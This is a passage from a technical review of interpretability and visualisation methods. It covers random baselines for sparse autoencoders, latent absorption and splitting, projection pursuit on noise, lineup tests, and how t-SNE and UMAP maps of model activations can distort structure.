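Korznikov and colleagues also kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each latent fires, and the decoder holds the latents' directions. They froze the decoder at its random starting values, froze the encoder, or constrained each decoder direction to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They trained the remaining parts normally.

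The evaluation of these baselines included three tests besides reconstruction. The explanation score was the detection test described above. The probing test measured how well one or five latents could identify a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. The editing test replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave its language as French.

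The baselines reached an explanation score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
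| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The main comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use the best baseline for each test. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test. The frozen decoder did well at probing and badly at editing, and the constrained decoder did the reverse. Across models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

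The constrained decoder is also not entirely random. It can still learn a good deal about the features, and its encoder trains without restriction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any chosen feature, whereas the best match among the 73,728 random starting directions would be only about 0.1 by chance. However, Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity to such a feature at about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

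These results show that a latent can get a reasonably good score even when its direction is far from any feature of the network, so the score alone is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a feature. They don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

### Splitting, absorption and co-occurrence

Shi and colleagues review several ways that accurate descriptions of single latents can still give a misleading picture of the whole dictionary.

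In feature splitting, one feature of the network becomes several latents. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model must track the order of the names. The order is a single yes-or-no property, but the autoencoder spread it across at least ten latents, each active on a small and apparently arbitrary set of prompts. Someone reading the latents individually would probably miss the property. Splitting also doesn't prove that the network makes finer distinctions. On artificial data with only two clusters, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents achieved a better training score than the best dictionary of two.

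Because of absorption, a latent that seems to track a feature cleanly can fail to fire on some inputs with that feature. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 that fired on words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", encoded the word's first letter instead. Removing the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming that letter, while removing any other latent had little effect.

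The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose feature A is active on 10% of inputs, and feature B is active on a tenth of those inputs and no others. With one latent for each feature, the average total activation is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. If B's latent instead represents A and B together, A's latent can stay inactive whenever B is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average falls to 0.10, so training favours the second solution. The firing rate of A's latent falls only from 10% to 9%, and every example that activates it still contains A, so a reader of its top examples would see nothing wrong.

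Explanation scores can improve as absorption gets worse. In SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents raised the explanation scores of all seven designs tested. It also increased absorption in every design except Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

As with the pairs of on/off neurons, the firing rates of individual latents don't determine their co-occurrence, meaning which latents fire together. In Llama 3.1, Bhalla and colleagues found groups of latents that jointly covered concepts such as colours and days of the week. Co-occurrence statistics separated these groups, while comparing the latents' decoder directions did not. A description of one such latent might correctly identify a few days of the week without revealing that the latent is part of a representation of all seven.

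### Tests that distinguish learned latents

Some tests do separate trained networks and autoencoders from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained to predict chess moves, where autoencoder features can be checked against the actual state of the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a random transformer. Linear probes on the trained model reached 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some of the information. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts need not be sparse in the input. A random network can therefore look interpretable on text by preserving word identity, but preserving the identity of chess moves does little to make it look interpretable.

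Learned directions also matter in some language tasks. In the task with Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of changing the prompt, and an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained autoencoder with a random one that has the same number of latents (131,072) and nearly the same average number active. The random version did clearly worse on the matching task, even with the same extra weight on rare latents. It was an imperfect control because its activity was spread less evenly over tokens and 11% of its latents never fired in a calibration sample.

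Korznikov and colleagues propose training their three baselines on the same data as any new autoencoder, using several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each test separately. Heap and colleagues recommend randomised transformers as a routine control, and better measures of how abstract a latent is.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked SAEBench's tests by repeating them with different random seeds on the same autoencoder. Two explanation scores had to differ by at least 0.016 before the difference was reliable, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small. Two other tests, which remove latents and measure the effect on probes, could give worse scores as the autoencoder trained for longer, and Chanin recommends dropping them. The most reliable alternative was a version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five, but even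 this did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. Chanin could not check explanation scores against known features, because those features were synthetic and had no meaning that could be put into words.

Another useful check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates how likely each latent is to reappear. According to Shi and colleagues, the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms. But the unstable latents tend to lie within a subspace that does reappear, so different runs may divide the same information among different directions. A description of one unstable latent may therefore not apply to the next run.

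## What people can read from plots of many variables

Plotting the data can reveal what a single number hides about a neuron or a latent, and for two variables this works very well. In the standard demonstration, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets in 1973, each with eleven pairs of values x and y. In all four, x has a mean of 9 and a variance of 11, y has a mean of 7.50 and a variance of about 4.12, their correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. The scatter plots look nothing alike. The first is a loose cloud around the line, the second is a smooth curve, and the third is a perfect straight line with one outlier. In the fourth, ten points share the same x, and the eleventh alone determines the slope.

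In 2017, Justin Matejka and George Fitzmaurice automated a way to make scatter plots that look different but have nearly the same summary statistics. Their program moved the points of a plot a little at a time and kept only moves that left the means, standard deviations and correlation unchanged to two decimal places. Starting from a drawing of a dinosaur, it produced a dozen other pictures, including a star and a bullseye.

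These examples hold only a handful of numbers fixed, though people often quote them against summary statistics in general. Full histograms of x and y would distinguish Anscombe's four sets. The shuffled pentagon is a stronger case for plotting, because its histograms and covariance stay the same while a scatter plot shows a star turning into a cross.

### The number of plots

The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates in its residual stream, which form 294,528 pairs. A scatterplot matrix is a grid with one small scatter plot for each pair, so reading the matrix for a single layer would take about 82 hours at one second per plot.

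Reading every pairwise plot would still not be enough. In the parity example, an even number of the three on/off neurons is always on, and every pairwise plot makes the neurons look independent. A three-dimensional plot would immediately show the rule, since the data occupy only four of a cube's eight corners. But 768 neurons have about 75 million triples, and a parity rule over four neurons would not appear in any of their plots.

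Parallel coordinates plots save space by replacing the grid with one vertical axis for each variable, placed side by side. Each data point becomes a line that crosses every axis at that point's value. Dozens of variables fit on a page, but a viewer can directly compare only neighbouring axes. One ordering of 768 axes shows 767 pairs, so showing every pair takes 384 orderings.

### Judging correlation

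Li, Martens and van Wijk (2010), in *Judging Correlation from Scatterplots and Parallel Coordinate Plots*, asked 25 participants to report the correlation they saw between two variables. The researchers varied the type of plot, the number of points and the viewing time. Participants judged correlation significantly better from scatterplots than from parallel coordinate plots.

Lane Harrison and colleagues tested nine types of chart with a different task. According to Kay and Heer (2015), participants saw two charts of the same type and chose the one with the higher correlation, while a staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty based on their answers. Kay and Heer reanalysed the data and found that only scatterplots gave high precision for both positive and negative correlations, with little variation between people.

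People estimate positive correlations from parallel coordinates much more poorly than negative ones, according to earlier evidence cited in *Impacts of aspect ratio on task accuracy in parallel coordinates* (Garner, Burton and Johansson Fernstad, 2024). This may be because a perfect negative correlation makes all the lines between two axes cross at one point, and even a small departure visibly blurs the crossing. A perfect positive correlation gives parallel lines, which have no such landmark. Flipping one axis turns a positive correlation into a negative one, but an analyst has to suspect the correlation first.

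### Finding clusters

Findings conflict on whether scatterplots or parallel coordinates are better for identifying clusters. Danny Holten and Jarke van Wijk compared several variants of parallel coordinates, and people identified clusters noticeably better with the variant that embedded small scatterplots between the axes. In a direct comparison of data tables, scatterplots and parallel coordinates, however, parallel coordinates were generally better for finding clusters, outliers and changes, while tables were best for looking up single values. The two experiments used different displays and tasks, so neither refutes the other.

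People also miss clusters in ordinary scatterplots. Quadri and Rosen (2020), in *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots*, generated plots with 4 to 12 clusters and gave participants up to 20 seconds to count them. In a preliminary experiment with usable data from 26 participants, people undercounted by an average of 3.27 clusters. Part of the undercount came from the plots themselves, because the program placed clusters at random and some overlapped so much that they formed a single blob. The spread of the clusters affected the error more than the number of points did.

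The correlation and counting experiments showed only two variables at a time. In a later review, *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, Quadri and Rosen (2021) warn that most findings in this field have never been replicated, and that results from small, contrived displays may not transfer to real ones. A plot with hundreds of axes is very different from those small displays.

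### Faces and moving projections

In 1973 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed drawing each data point as a cartoon face, with up to 18 variables controlling features such as the size of the eyes and the curve of the mouth. He hoped that people's skill at recognising faces would carry over to reading data.

The results have been disappointing. Chernoff and Haseeb Rizvi asked people to sort faces into two groups. The choice of which variable controls which facial feature is arbitrary, but they found that randomly changing it could alter the error rate by about 25%. Michael Lee and colleagues (2003) had people answer questions about sets of on/off data. With faces, people answered slowly, inaccurately and with little confidence. They answered faster with maps that placed similar items close together, but were accurate only when the maps used one of the two measures of similarity tested.

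Daniel Asimov's grand tour (1985) projects the data onto a plane, turns the plane smoothly through the space of variables, and shows the changing projection as a film. Given enough time, the film comes arbitrarily close to every possible two-dimensional projection, including those that mix many variables.

Searching through random planes for structure can take too long. Suppose the structure, such as a gap between two groups, lies along one direction in d dimensions. The chance that a random plane comes within an angle θ of that direction is exactly (sin θ)^(d−2).

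| Variables | Within 20° | Within 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 16 |
| 20 | 1 in 240 million | 1 in 512 |
| 50 | 1 in 2 × 10²² | 1 in 17 million |

A view 45° away from the direction of a gap still shows 71% of its width, so a viewer could find a wide gap among ten or twenty variables in a reasonable time. With 768 variables, a random tour would practically never reach such a view.

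User studies of tours have used data with few variables. Nicholas Spyrison, Dianne Cook and Kimbal Marriott asked 108 online participants which variables separated two clusters in data with four or six variables. Even with so few variables, participants were much more accurate with a radial tour, which rotates one chosen variable in and out of view, than with an undirected grand tour or static plots of principal components.

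### Projection pursuit

A computer can search for interesting projections much faster than a person can look through them. Projection pursuit scores each projection by how interesting it looks, then adjusts the direction to raise the score. Joseph Kruskal proposed the idea, and Jerome Friedman and John Tukey turned it into a practical method in 1974. Friedman and Tukey scored how clustered the projected points were. Many later versions score how far the points' distribution is from a Gaussian, as independent component analysis does.

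Excess kurtosis is a common choice. Its minimum is −2, which occurs only when half the points share one value and the other half share another. A very negative excess kurtosis therefore looks like strong evidence for two groups.

A search over many directions also finds patterns that are there by chance. A direction has one weight per variable, so with n data points and at least n − 1 variables, there are enough weights to give the points almost any projected values, whatever the data are. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove a two-dimensional version. If no points are redundant, then for any arrangement of n points on a page, some projection of the data looks similar to it. They chose an arbitrary picture and found a projection of 400 face photographs, with 10,304 pixels each, that looked like it. In 62 tissue samples with measurements of 2,000 genes, they also found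 a projection that separated tumours from normal tissue exactly as they had drawn it beforehand.

*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) shows that such accidents can score better than a real signal. It considers data in which a few dimensions contain two real groups and the rest are Gaussian noise. If n is even and there are at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some direction made only of noise has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, although its true value is zero. If the signal occupies at most n − 2 dimensions, no direction within it can match that score. The search therefore picks the noise direction, even though the data contain enough information to tell the real groups apart.

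Checking the winning direction on fresh data reveals the mistake, because the kurtosis along that direction returns to about zero, but the search still has not found the real groups. Restricting the search to the dimensions with signal prevents this failure when the signal has negative excess kurtosis, but someone studying a neural network rarely knows those dimensions in advance.

### When noise has striking projections

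Researchers usually have more inputs than neurons, which helps, but the danger fades only gradually. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out what pure Gaussian noise can show as the number of variables p and the number of samples n both grow:

| Ratio p/n | Possible projections of pure noise |
|---|---|
| Tends to infinity | Any distribution at all |
| Tends to a positive constant | Some non-Gaussian distributions, but not all |
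| Tends to zero | Only Gaussians |

*Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) points out that this does not contradict the theorem of Diaconis and Freedman. Most projections look Gaussian, but a search doesn't pick a typical one.

In the middle case, the limits depend on p/n, the ratio of variables to samples. If each variable has a variance of 1 and there are fewer samples than variables, noise can look like any distribution whose mean square is at most p/n − 1. With twice as many variables as samples, that includes any distribution with a mean square of up to 1, even one with two perfectly separate groups.

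Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, found the exact limit on how far from a standard Gaussian any projection of noise can be. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points have to move, in root mean square, to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible distance is

√(p/n).

For 768 neurons, this limit is 1 standard deviation with 768 inputs, 0.28 with 10,000 and 0.028 with a million. The projection that reaches the limit is a wider bell curve, so the largest distance does not imply the most unusual shape. Once samples outnumber variables, noise cannot collapse onto a few separate values, so it cannot form two perfectly sharp spikes in large samples.

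Dümbgen and Zerial bound the effect of searching in another way. For a direction chosen without looking at the data, the error in the projection's cumulative distribution is typically at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For the worst direction, the bound grows to about √(p/n), up to a constant factor, where p is the number of neurons. With 768 neurons, that is about 28 times larger, however many inputs there are. It can therefore be quite ordinary for a search to find a projection that would have been remarkable if chosen in advance.

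In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) determine exactly which projections of noise a broad class of algorithms, including many that follow gradients, can find. Other strange projections may exist by chance but be too hard for these algorithms to find. If one of these algorithms nevertheless finds such a projection in real data, Huang and colleagues regard that as a sign of real structure.

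All these limits assume independent samples. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so ten thousand tokens probably reduce the risk of finding patterns in noise less than the formula suggests. Researchers can also reduce this risk by searching only projections that use a few of the variables, with a histogram of one neuron as the extreme case. Bickel and colleagues show that such projections remain Gaussian when the data are noise. But this restriction excludes any feature that the network spreads over many neurons.

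Labels make it even easier to find accidental patterns. In pure noise with 100 variables and two groups of 15 points, the group averages differ by about 0.37 standard deviations in any one variable. Along the line that joins the two averages, they differ by about 3.7, and a plot in two colours shows two clearly separate clouds. Huang and colleagues recall an old result that a flat boundary through the origin can usually separate randomly labelled noise perfectly as long as there are fewer than two samples per variable. For 768 neurons, that limit is about 1,500 inputs.

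### The lineup protocol

Cook (2015) describes in *Data Visualization* a study that measured gene activity in the brains of 48 wasps, twelve from each of four roles in the colony. A plot based on 40 genes, projected to separate the groups as well as possible, showed four distinct clusters. When Cook and colleagues shuffled the role labels and searched for the best projection again, the clusters were just as distinct. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* that the published separation was an error. The plot was therefore not evidence that the wasps' brains differ by role, though they may.

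They used the lineup protocol, which Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009. A program places the plot of the real data at a random position among m − 1 null plots, which it draws in the same way from data without the structure being tested. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data also lack that structure, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/m, so the false-alarm rate is 5% with the usual 20 plots.

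More viewers make the test stricter. If five viewers choose independently, the chance that at least two pick the real plot by luck is 2.3%, and the chance that at least three do is 0.1%. Viewers of the same lineup aren't fully independent, though, because one odd null plot can attract or distract all of them. In *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014) describe a lineup in which 12 of 72 people picked the real plot. Independent guesses would produce that result about once in 4,000 lineups. Allowing for the shared plots raises the probability to 0.0077, or about once in 130.

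Across ten online experiments, Majumder and colleagues found that people's skill varied substantially but depended little on age, gender, education or country. Practice made viewers faster but no more accurate. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) adds that the result of a lineup also depends on the viewers' visual acuity and the design of the plot, so a lineup isn't simply an unbiased statistical test.

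*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of a lineup's power, meaning how often it detects structure that is present. In the study, 443 people made 7,974 judgements about plots of the errors left after fitting a straight line. In each lineup of 20 plots, one came from data that did not suit the line.

| Problem in the real plot | Lineups that detected it | Conventional test |
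|---|---|---|
| Curved pattern | 32% | 69% |
| Uneven spread | 56% | 76% |

The conventional tests also caught all but one of the cases that the viewers caught. Li and colleagues count the viewers' lower sensitivity as an advantage, because the tests often flag departures too small to matter. That is reasonable when checking a regression, but when someone is looking for a rare feature in a network, the faint pattern may be the important one. The lineup's main advantage is that nobody has to specify the pattern beforehand. Each conventional test was good at detecting the problem it was designed for and usually missed others unless they were severe.

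Bolukbasi and colleagues used much the same logic when they mixed BERT's top sentences with random ones and hid which was which. What a lineup of activation plots can show depends on the null data. If a search found the projection, the program must run the same search on each null data set, as in the wasp example. Comparing the best projection from a search with unsearched noise would make almost any data look structured.

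Even a correct lineup tests only structure that the plot can display. If a lineup for the parity example mixed a scatter plot of two of the neurons with null plots made by shuffling their columns, viewers would pick the real plot only about one time in 20, however many of them looked.

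## What t-SNE and UMAP maps preserve and distort

Grand tours and projection pursuit show only linear projections. Researchers who want a single picture of a layer's activations often use t-SNE or UMAP instead. Both methods place each activation vector on the page and adjust the positions until close neighbours in the data are close on the page. They use the distances between whole vectors, so the map depends on how the neurons vary together. Rotating the activations preserves these distances, but shuffling each neuron's values across inputs separately would change them.

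### How t-SNE places the points

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton describe a procedure with three steps. It begins by turning distances in the data into neighbour probabilities. For points xᵢ and xⱼ,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every point except i. This is the chance of drawing point j if a Gaussian centred on point i sets the odds. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The program chooses it so that each point has the same perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the distribution's entropy in bits and roughly counts the point's effective neighbours. Users usually set the perplexity between 5 and 50. Averaging the two directions gives one number per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, for n points.

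The next step defines matching probabilities for the positions y on the page:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs).

Finally, the program starts from a small random cloud and moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). Each pair of points behaves as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together when pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and pushes them apart when it is smaller. Early in the run, the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant such as 4 or 12. This "early exaggeration" gathers neighbours into tight groups that can still move past one another.

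The formula for q has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between points in many dimensions. Eleven points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Ignoring normalisation, two points with a similarity of 0.5 would be 0.83 apart under a Gaussian formula, exp(−d²), and 1 apart under t-SNE's. At a similarity of 0.01, the distances are about 2.1 and 10. The heavy tail therefore puts wide gaps between groups, which makes the groups easier to see but also makes them look more separate.

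UMAP, which Leland McInnes and colleagues published in 2018, links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight. It then places the points on the map so that weights computed from their positions match the original weights as closely as possible, using a cross-entropy to measure the mismatch. Unlike t-SNE, it does not normalise over all pairs, but it also focuses on preserving neighbours.

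### Why neighbours survive and other distances do not

The divergence penalises separating close neighbours more than placing distant points together. Since the p values and the q values each sum to 1, it equals the sum of p·ln(p/q) − p + q over all pairs, and no term is negative. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.0001, the map has pulled close neighbours apart, and the pair adds 0.036. If the two values are swapped, the map has put distant points together, and the pair adds 0.009.

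t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods in images of handwritten digits well enough for classification. Van der Maaten and Hinton gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour and were wrong 5.75% of the time using all 784 pixels, and 5.13% using only the two map coordinates.

The objective hardly distinguishes a cluster that is far away from one that is twice as far. If two points are 10σ apart, the Gaussian expression is about 10⁻²², and at 20σ it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so both are effectively zero. The clusters' relative positions on the map depend largely on the starting positions and on any points that lie between them.

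The map also loses the density of clusters. Suppose two distant clusters are identical except that one is ten times as wide. Every σᵢ in the wider cluster is then ten times as large, which cancels the larger distances and gives both clusters the same neighbour probabilities. Nothing in the objective then makes the wider cluster appear larger on the map. Bioconductor's *Chapter 5 Visualization*, a guide to analysing single-cell data, advises readers not to use the size of a group of cells on the map to judge how varied the cells are.

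t-SNE maps understate how isolated outliers are. The probabilities p(j|i) sum to 1 for every point, even one that is far from everything, so each point's pᵢⱼ values sum to at least 1/(2n), half the average. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this deliberately, because an outlier's position would otherwise hardly affect the objective. But a point placed far away on the map has q values near zero, so the attractive forces pull it back towards the others.

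### Real clusters and an impostor

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that early exaggeration finds clusters that are really there. They call a group of m points a cluster if pᵢⱼ is at least 1/(10nm) for every pair in it. If the exaggeration factor α and the step size h suit the data, the group's diameter on the page shrinks exponentially until it is at most

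c · h · (α · Σ pᵢⱼ + 1/n),

where c is a constant and the sum runs over points in other clusters. For well-separated clusters that sum is almost zero, so each cluster collapses nearly to a dot. The usual settings meet the conditions for up to about 20,000 points. Two clusters could in principle collapse to the same place, but from a random start this is extremely unlikely.

The theorem assumes that the data have clusters, so we can't use it to infer from a map whether they do. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, studied what a map can show about the data. Their main tool is the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²). The set of maps that t-SNE can settle on therefore stays the same too.

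Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 31.64 and 31.76, so all the points are now almost equally far from each other. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. In this example it falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Bergam and colleagues built an "impostor" of this kind from a real data set of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were far weaker than the original's, but the two t-SNE maps were practically indistinguishable.

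This doesn't contradict the 2017 theorem, because the theorem defines clusters by their neighbour probabilities, which are the same in the impostor and the original. The impostor also preserves the order of all the distances, so every cell keeps the same nearest neighbours. Only the size of the separation relative to the total distance has changed. t-SNE's insensitivity to this change can even be useful, because independent noise in thousands of extra dimensions also adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can still find groups despite the noise. A cluster on a map of activations could therefore reflect a real feature that accounts for a tiny share of the variance, but the map doesn't show how large that share is.

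More worryingly, t-SNE can draw strikingly different pictures of data with almost no structure. When Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than 1%, the picture depended on which changes they made.

They also proved that, for large data sets, the gap between an outlier and the other points in a final t-SNE map can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the other points (or 3.3 map units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice the gap was rarely above 0.2 diameters. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in.

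One badly placed point can also hide real clusters. t-SNE showed two clear groups in 400 points drawn from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, but the groups merged when the researchers added a point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, two points from the same Gaussian are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from its centre, so if the groups are not too far apart, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data. UMAP was less affected by a single such point, although several could still distort its clusters. It was as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant data, and it also drew the impostor dataset's clusters much like the original's.

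### Jumps and fractures

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, examine individual points instead of whole maps. They freeze a finished map, add one new data point, and find the position that optimizes the map's objective. They then move the new point gradually through the data and check whether its position on the map also changes gradually.

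A point's position on the map often doesn't change smoothly as the point moves through the original space. One test used 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians in two dimensions, so a perfectly faithful map was possible. A new point moved in a straight line from the centre of one Gaussian to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. Points in the overlap could belong to either group, but the map makes them appear to belong firmly to one. A low perplexity also gives the objective many local minima where points get stuck, which breaks the map into small, meaningless clusters.

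Each problem has its own diagnostic, and neither diagnostic requires class labels. The perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the map when its data change moderately, and is high near a jump. The singularity score measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes. When high singularity scores are scattered at random over the map, the perplexity is probably too low. On a rolled-up sheet of points that t-SNE had torn in two, the perturbation scores marked the points along the tear, while two earlier diagnostics flagged most of the map as unreliable.

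The researchers also tested the perturbation score on activations from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded its activations on CIFAR-10 test photographs and on pictures of textures, which belong to none of its classes. Some of the textures appeared inside neat clusters of deer, trucks and cars. Within three such clusters, the score identified the misplaced textures with an average AUC of 0.75. That is high enough to help choose which points to inspect, but too low to correct a map automatically.

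The method assumes that adding one point barely affects the others. In four data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, removing one point changed the map by 3% to 7% on average. The point at the mean in Bergam and colleagues' experiment violates this assumption, so good scores don't guarantee a good map.

### How people use the maps

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used t-SNE, UMAP or linear alternatives in tools for visual data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The researchers sorted the papers' purposes into seven tasks and judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed to preserve the distances between all points, for comparing distances between points or clusters, the separation of classes,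 or the density of clusters.

By this standard, UMAP had the highest rate of misuse of the four methods, and t-SNE had the most cases. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also unsuitable. Of all the papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Others defended t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data but used it for a task it handles badly. The pattern persisted in papers published after well-known guides to the two methods had appeared.

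These figures count mismatches between method and task, not false conclusions, and researchers may have used other methods to confirm what they saw on the map. The ratings are also debatable. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE as good for finding outliers because people found them well in a user study, but t-SNE hid the outliers in the fraud data. Whether an outlier stays visible evidently depends on the data, so measuring distances directly is a better way to search for rare cases.

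Interviews with 12 researchers who use the maps suggest why misuse continues. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the picture looked clear or attractive, and four of them didn't know what the settings did. Adjusting settings this way carries the same risk of finding accidental patterns as searching over projections. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would question anything less familiar. Five of eight specialists in these methods said misuse continues because t-SNE and UMAP have excellent software, while the alternatives are harder to find and run.

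Jeon and colleagues conclude that users know too little about the methods and have little incentive to learn more, so another paper warning them won't help much. They propose conference tutorials and software that warns about unsuitable settings but leaves the final choice to the user. For now, they suggest naming the task first, then choosing a method and a quality measure that fit it, tuning the settings against that measure instead of by eye, and marking the distorted points on the finished map.

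Chari and Pachter (2023) went further in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, arguing that the maps are unhelpful even for exploring data. They forced cell data into the shape of an elephant, and this picture preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected that it concerned only distances. They looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on maps of the same three data sets. With t-SNE and UMAP, more than 90% of these neighbours were of the same cell type, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. The cell types had originally been defined by clustering, which might favour maps that show clusters, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

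The maps did worse on their other measure. On every map, fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were also among its ten nearest in the data. t-SNE and UMAP therefore preserve a cell's general neighbourhood much better than its individual neighbours. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original data. The evidence from both sides seems to support this recommendation.

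### A map of GPT-2 and Llama

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used maps to explore language-model activations in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They ran passages from old books through GPT-2 and a Llama model, recorded the output of every attention layer and MLP, and plotted the vectors with PCA and UMAP. Their main finding is that attention and MLP outputs are clearly separate in the middle blocks.

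A PCA plot can give stronger evidence than a UMAP map that attention and MLP vectors form separate groups. PCA is a linear projection that doesn't use the labels "attention" and "MLP". If a straight line divides the two groups on a PCA plot, a flat boundary must divide the same vectors in the full space. A gap on a UMAP map suggests only that most vectors have neighbours of their own kind, and its width is not a reliable measure of how far apart the groups are. A direct check would be to train a linear classifier on full vectors from some books and test it on vectors from others. Comparing the distance between the group averages with the spread inside each group would show how large the separation is.

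Ning and colleagues also report that vectors at the first position in a text are exceptionally long, which matches research on massive activations. They measured these lengths in the full space, so the claim doesn't depend on a neighbour map, which would have been a poor way to discover the pattern.

A third claim is that GPT-2's position vectors, which encode each token's position in the text, form a helix in many dimensions. A linear projection can't bend a straight sequence into a curve, so a curve on a PCA plot is present in the data. But PCA tends to produce wave-like components from any sequence that changes smoothly, so looping curves don't prove that the model encodes position as a rotation. Stronger evidence would be that the similarity between full position vectors rises and falls regularly with the distance between positions. A t-SNE map couldn't settle the question, because Linderman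 and Steinerberger found that t-SNE's default settings tangle even a straight line.

The relative positions of clusters need the most caution. Ning and colleagues chose UMAP over t-SNE because they expected it to preserve global relationships better. Jeon and colleagues found that papers often make this claim and that it doesn't always hold. If a UMAP map seems to show activations shifting steadily across the page from block to block, that pattern should be checked against the distances between the blocks' average vectors.

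Maps that plot each sparse autoencoder latent's direction as a point have similar problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses them to compare models trained on different data, and describes the maps as exploratory. UMAP can arrange the same data differently from run to run, so such comparisons need several runs or a direct comparison of the directions.

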